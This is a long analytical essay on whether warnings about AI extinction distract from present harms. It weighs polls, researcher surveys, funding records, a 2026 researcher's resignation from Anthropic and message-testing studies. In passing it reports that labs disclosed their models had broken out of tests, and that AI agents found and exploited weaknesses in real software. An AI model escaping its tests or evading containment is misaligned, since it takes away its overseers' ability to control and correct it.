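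Polling suggests that the two kinds of concern also coexist outside experiments. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten American adults said the government should prioritize protecting workers, and about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, so at least six in ten must want both. The poll followed a summer full of warnings and incidents, and most people still wanted protecting workers to be a priority. The poll can't show whether even more people would have wanted this without the warnings.

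### Public debate, law and money

Critics usually have public debate in mind, and there the argument has more steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles in the press. In their version, critics claim that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
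- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems.

The critics must also assume that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than the warnings do, because its success would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. That is plausible for the 2023 boom, but they go too far in saying there is no evidence that the warnings contributed. Musk and Altman praised *Superintelligence* in the months before they founded OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that would not show that they distracted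 from present harms, because the money could also pay for work on those harms.

AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, dominated policy discussions while playing down risks. They think AI executives owe their influence to money and power they already had. They accept that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but see this as normal corporate behaviour that does not depend on talk of extinction.

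Their evidence about how companies frame the debate is thinner. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who took an image generator offline in 2024 and called its biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable". They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. These cases show that companies respond to present embarrassments and sometimes try to limit discussion of risk. But two cases can't establish how companies usually talk, and a company could do both things while its chief executive warned about superintelligence.

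Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 because he thought it held back American companies. Work on present harms can therefore lose political support for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings.

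The remaining premise fails if attention to one danger of AI makes people more alert to others. Swoboda and colleagues think this often happens, but they concede that there may be real trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want developers to focus on cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction might expect that to achieve nothing. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want to check the reasoning themselves. Most of it holds up, but it shows only that the critics haven't proved their case, not that they are wrong.

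For positive evidence, Swoboda and colleagues rely on figures from 2023, when extinction became front-page news. The table shows Google searches for four topics, measured in standard deviations. The middle column compares searches after that spring's burst of warnings with searches between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. The last column gives the estimated effect of a one-unit rise in searches about existential risk on searches for each topic.

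| Search topic | Change after the warnings | Estimated effect of existential-risk searches (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) |
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) |

The estimates come from a simple model of what drives people's searches:

searches for a topic = *b* × searches about existential risk + *c* × searches about AI in general + everything else

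In the last column, a negative *b* means that searches about existential risk took interest away from the topic, after controlling for overall interest in AI.

Interest in three of the four topics rose, which is evidence against a large distraction. But the estimates for copyright and AI ethics are below zero across their whole range, which gives critics a little support. Lawsuits by artists and writers could have raised interest in copyright while the warnings kept it from rising further. The model gives the right answer only if "everything else" is unrelated to searches about existential risk, which is unlikely because so much happened that spring. All these effects are small, and the figures are weak evidence in either direction.

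Prominent AI ethics researchers did not lose their audience either. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had sudden jumps in Twitter followers around the time of the warnings or soon after.

Grants are a better measure of resources than searches. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Ford's grants to Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

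None of this suggests that the field is losing its funding. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, and these records stop at the end of 2023, so a slower decline wouldn't appear in them. They also can't show what the same groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. A better test would be whether funders that support both kinds of work gave less to one when they gave more to the other.

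A stronger reply from critics is that a few institutions decide what everyone else will work on. A government that calls its main AI meeting a safety summit influences which experts get invited, which agencies get staff and what research officials pay for afterwards. At Britain's summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued in 2024 that this summit and a parallel G7 process focused too much on technical safety and catastrophe, which drew attention away from well-documented problems such as discrimination, loss of privacy and exploited labour.

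The organizers had said in advance that they did not mean to play down present harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also focus on warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. This is a fair defence of one meeting, but it is weaker for harms that also cross borders, such as the treatment of workers in poor countries who label data for companies in rich ones.

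Such influence could spread through language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that descriptions of AI affect both how people understand it and what roles they let it play in society. Officials who picture AI as an agent with plans of its own might well commission different research from officials who picture it as a faulty product. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect hasn't been measured. Experiments on the public can't test it, because the people who set research agendas are few and already well informed. Researchers would have to compare the meetings, job advertisements and research budgets of AI agencies before and after they took up existential risk, and work out what they would have done otherwise.

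### What researchers want and what they study

Researchers have said in surveys that they want more safety research. AI Impacts, which also reported Etzioni's poll, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The options ranged from "much less" to "much more". The table gives the share who chose "more" or "much more".

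| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

In 2023 AI Impacts invited people from six conferences and journals instead of two, but the people from the added venues gave similar answers, so the change in sample probably matters little. The definition of safety research matters more, because it covered any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. The examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. A researcher who cared only about unreliable models could therefore answer "much more" without considering extinction.

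Respondents answered relative to current priorities, so the similar answers in 2022 and 2023 don't mean that researchers wanted the same amount of safety research in both years. Safety research was growing, so those who wanted more of it in 2023 wanted a larger total than those who had wanted more in 2022. But respondents didn't have to say what should shrink to make room, so, like Hoes and Gilardi's participants, they could support one thing without giving up another.

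How much researchers worry about extinction depends heavily on how they are asked. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of the respondents put it at 5% or more, Scientific American reported. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand and describes the result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which gives its answer in the title: the survey "suggests not".

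The two results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance when asked directly and still name misinformation as their main worry, because misinformation is already happening. The open-ended question is more useful for testing the distraction argument because it shows which concerns researchers raise without prompting. After ten years of books and a year of front-page warnings, extinction had not displaced other concerns for most researchers.

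The London team did its fieldwork in the summer of 2024, before there were models that reason at length before answering. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% supported it.

By autumn 2026 researchers seemed more anxious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result and the "four in ten" from 2024 don't establish a trend, because opposing development "as fast as possible" is a much milder position than wanting to slow it down, and different researchers may have answered. Even a real increase would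 not be evidence of distraction, because someone could want a slowdown to give society time to deal with job losses or cyberattacks.

Researchers have also asked AI risk specialists to rank their concerns. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries decided which risks were most urgent, who was most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. Ranking is closer to a real choice than rating, because one risk can move up only if another moves down. Repeating the exercise every year with the same people would show whether warnings about catastrophe push other concerns down the ranking.

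Researchers' publications are better evidence than their stated preferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 papers related to AI safety published between 2017 and 2022. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but these papers made up only about 2% of AI research.

That share limits how much harm safety research could have done to the rest of the field. If every one of those papers had replaced a paper on something else in AI, the other work would have been about 2% smaller. Cho's complaint that talk of extinction was sucking the air out of the room therefore can't be true of machine-learning papers, though it could still be true of Senate hearings. But AI ethics is a far smaller field, and if most of the safety papers had come at its expense, the loss could have been serious without showing up in a share of all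 AI research.

Many safety papers aren't about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviews several hundred peer-reviewed papers and finds a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models harder to fool with specially designed inputs and explaining how a model reaches its answers. This is the engineering-style work that Hooker and Dietterich want more of. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the emphasis on existential risk for a different reason. They think it gives the public a false idea of what the field does and may keep out researchers who care about safety but come to it from another direction.

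Major AI breakthroughs, a much larger force than extinction warnings, may also be narrowing what researchers study. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer-science research from 1990 to 2025. They found signs that these breakthroughs draw so much attention to the winning approach that fewer other ideas get explored. If research on some neglected harm stalled after 2022, the success of language models would explain it at least as well as the warnings would. To blame the warnings, a critic would have to show that the topic lost more ground than others with no connection to AI risk.

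### Books, models and incidents

It is hard to credit books with the growth of interest in safety, or to blame them for any decline elsewhere, because too many other things happened in the same years.

Neither ChatGPT nor the warnings of 2023 can explain most of the rise in the AI Impacts figures. The share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose 20 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the open letters, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* followed in 2023. When AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, the share had risen by only one more point.

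The books of 2014 to 2020 might explain some of the increase, since four of the best known came out between the first two surveys. But GPT-3 and widely reported cases of bias in face recognition also appeared in that period. The conferences also grew enormously, so many of the people who answered in 2022 had not been publishing there in 2016. Newcomers with different views could have raised the average even if no researcher had changed their mind.

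The events of 2026 are even harder to disentangle. In July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The statement is partly a request for research, so it bears directly on research priorities. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

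Some signatories said they signed because of what they had seen at work. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan wrote that the pace of progress kept surprising her even as she updated her predictions. Neither explanation refers to a book. But Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, explained his decision to reporters by comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good. The incidents may have persuaded people to act while the older writing gave them a way to understand what they were seeing. If so, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two.

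Sam Altman's change of tone is easier to trace to an event. He told interviewers that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Reading *Superintelligence* had not slowed him down. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes much of the new alarm to a year of leaps in what AI can do, including research on AI. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names both the incidents and researchers' new warnings as causes, which would be hard to separate because some of the warnings were about the incidents.

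Better-timed surveys could separate the possible causes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, about ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the same researchers had answered the same questions just before the book came out, in early 2026, and again that autumn. A change between the first two surveys would be more likely to come from the book or from new models released that winter, and a change between the last two would point to the incidents. Existing polls can't replace such surveys. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each pollster worded the question differently, and they polled the public rather than researchers.

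Translations might also help measure a book's influence. A new model usually reaches most countries within days, but a book may take a year or more to appear in another language. If interest in safety rose in each country soon after the local edition came out, and not when the models arrived, that would be fairly good evidence that the book had an effect. This test would work better for officials and students than for ML researchers, most of whom read English.

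Grant application dates are more useful than publication dates for studying whether extinction warnings affect research. Researchers can apply for a grant within weeks of a book's release, but a paper published three months after the book was almost certainly under way before it. Funders' records would include rejected applications, so they could show whether proposals on bias or surveillance began to fail more often as proposals on existential risk increased, or whether researchers simply stopped submitting them.

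## Researchers' standing with the public and governments

Funders and officials also often decide which researchers to believe based on who is speaking and what that person has to gain. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the fullest recent example, because his colleagues, politicians, a Pentagon official and the press all reacted to his warning within days.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

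Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that AI developers sincerely believed their work could "kill us all" before the decade ended and that this was not a marketing stunt, although many senior people chose milder words for the press.

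His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two days later, the first post had passed 150 million views (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). No book about AI has spread that fast, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

Within 72 hours, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected similar warnings from eight other people in the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that thinking about how to stop such a catastrophe had been "literally my day job". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely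 literal extinction was, but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Constantin reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said more senior employees were generally more worried.

Paul Christiano's support carried particular weight because he had headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). All these people chose to speak, so their posts can't show what most lab staff think.

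The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning. At a defence industry conference, he described a "doom loop" of worries about unemployment, data centres and human extinction that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation within the industry and with the government could reduce the harms. But Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic over the safeguards it wanted on military uses of its models. The talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael was also in charge of speeding up the armed forces' use of AI, so he had reasons to dismiss the warning whether or not it was sound.

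### Sincere or selling

Sceptics had suspected for years that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. That July, Anthropic had run a commercial about asking "hard questions". Landymore (2026) wrote in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that the commercial implied the technology might kill everyone. The same month, Crilly (2026) reported in *Security expert* that one expert considered Anthropic's warnings about its own models pure hype. When Coxon posted, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

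Coxon's best answer was that he had given up money. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation. How much this should sway a sceptic depends on a ratio:

odds that he is sincere = odds before he quit × (chance a sincere person would quit like this ÷ chance a promoter would)

A sceptic might start by thinking Coxon was as likely to be promoting AI as warning about it. If a sincere researcher is ten times as likely as a promoter to leave just before a payout, Coxon's departure raises the odds of sincerity to ten to one, a probability of about 91%. A warning in a commercial barely changes the odds, because a promoter would be at least as willing to pay for one. Hubinger and the others who still worked at the labs had given up nothing by posting. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn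 his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so when the company went public.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks may be real, but argues that even sincere warnings advertise AI, "intentional or not", because a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilization sounds capable of routine office work. He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though ChatGPT's success explains much of that. In a study of more than seventy AI commercials, he also found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies have other ways to sell AI. His argument is more persuasive about investors, who may well pay more for a company whose staff think it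 is close to superintelligence.

### An insider and a book

Soares found that most people who work in AI declined to comment on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. A year later, lab employees volunteered support for Coxon under their own names. At least two things besides the speaker had changed by then, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people believe insiders more readily than authors.

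Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone, while Yudkowsky and Soares write that it *will* if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Hubinger could therefore agree with Coxon while thinking survival through the next decade more likely than not, and Wolfe could share Coxon's alarm without estimating the probability of disaster. Coxon's warning also came after the labs disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests, which made a warning about losing control easier to believe.

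Part of Coxon's message was about what people at the labs believe. Having worked with them gave him an advantage over any outside author, and several of his colleagues confirmed what he said. His job had also given him a close view of how fast models were improving, which bears on whether AI will kill anyone, but he had no more access than Yudkowsky to systems that do not exist yet. He told Anderson Cooper on CNN that what scared him was the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, which is I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s.

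The two warnings also reached different people. Of the 89 people Kestin and Soares surveyed at the Harvard talk, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who go to hear an author speak are often partly persuaded already, whereas Coxon's posts reached many people who had not sought them out.

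Officials' reactions don't clearly favour the insider over the author. Five national security professionals had strongly endorsed the book, and a senior defence official dismissed Coxon. But Senator Bernie Sanders treated insiders' testimony as the reason to act, because "the very people building this technology" were admitting the danger. These are individual reactions. A fair test would give similar audiences the same warning, attributed to a departing employee for some and to an author for others.

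### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages rather than messengers. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which statements about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 statements, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four statements chosen at random, from which the person picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, the score from such a test is:

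score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A score of zero means that people picked a statement as best and worst equally often. The themes came out like this:

| Theme | Overall result | Who responded best |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, with the most consistent scores | The same group, and women |
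| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, who still put it fourth of six |

Each statement appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain why existential risk came last. But the scores only compare messages with one another, and a message that comes last might still persuade many people. The scores can't be converted into a standard effect size, such as how many more people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, because the test had no group that read nothing and did not record whether anyone acted. Three statements are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single statement can shift a theme's average. One about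 an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was zero without it.

The result for jobs is less encouraging than it looks, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, so people don't reject every message about mass death.

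Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They give the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example of a message that people may notice and then dismiss. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which was about nuclear war and did affect opinion. They suggest that audiences could relate to it because they remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War.

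All four work in advocacy, communications or policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, and the others are at the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their jobs give them an interest in finding that campaigns need careful messages. But they have no obvious interest in finding that talk of extinction fails, since they take the danger seriously and say that early warnings moved them to act.

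The test also took place before the Hugging Face attack. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an argument that worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and don't represent the public, but the result suggests campaigners could put extinction last instead of leaving it out.

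Neither study tested whether people would trust a researcher more for talking this way. Coxon complained that senior people say milder things in public than in private, and the same complaint would apply to a researcher who feared extinction but talked only about jobs.

### Whom the public trusts

Many Americans were worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, a Yahoo News/YouGov survey found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the higher figure in its title, but it came from a different poll, so the ten-point difference can't show how much he influenced opinion.

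YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so politics probably affected how people received them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a similar split before Coxon posted. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%.

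Polls on trust rarely separate researchers from the companies that employ many of them. In May 2026, 78% of adults told CBS News (2026) that "AI companies and developers" were promoting AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that Americans would rather have scientific bodies and regulators make decisions about advanced AI than companies, which ranked fourth. None of these results shows whether a warning changed anyone's opinion of researchers.

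The reactions to Coxon suggest that warnings can make researchers look responsible, as Sanders thought, because they are telling the public something their employers might prefer to keep quiet. Warnings can also make researchers look alarmist, as Michael thought, or reckless, because they keep building something they say could kill everyone. Zeteo took the warnings seriously but was scathing about the people giving them, asking what had taken them so long and what Hubinger had been doing at work if Anthropic still had no plan for alignment.

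People can believe researchers about the danger and still not trust them to manage it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from the end of September, fits that pattern, with 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% wanting independent safety standards for AI companies. But many of them may have wanted such standards anyway, since Americans were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. The charge of recklessness also applies mainly to lab staff, and less to university researchers who issue the same warning.

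### Laws and public money

In response to Coxon's post, Sanders said within a day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The post gave him new support for regulation, which he had already called for. The following week, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Neither statement changed the law. Public demand for regulation had also been growing before the post. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

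Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that earlier warnings moved the public to demand laws. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's safety summit. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Officials can act without public pressure, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that searches are a crude measure of public demand. They hope that anger about cases like Raine's will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

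Canada and Germany have funded Bengio's LawZero, the clearest example of public research money going to someone who has warned about extinction. His scientific standing may have mattered more than his warnings, since few researchers could attract so much funding with the same message.

Evidence that warnings led to rules on open publication is even weaker. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then lifted them after the company added safeguards. Such controls limit who can use a model, not what researchers may publish about it, and concern about hacking could explain them without any fear of extinction.

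A company can also lose government support by being cautious, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. However, the dispute was over limits on military use, and the commerce secretary said that Anthropic was back on good terms with the administration.

### Threats to safety

At least one violent attack has been linked to AI-risk writing. The suspected attacker had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a campaign group, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes the attack to the "doomer" canon and suggests that it may have been a foreseeable result of how the safety community warned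 about AI.

This is a single case, and 34 forum messages are weak evidence of why one reader turned to violence when so many others did not. Transformer also reports that AI safety insiders condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI outside the movement celebrated it. So hostility toward people who build AI has other sources too, and researchers could face it even if nobody wrote about extinction.
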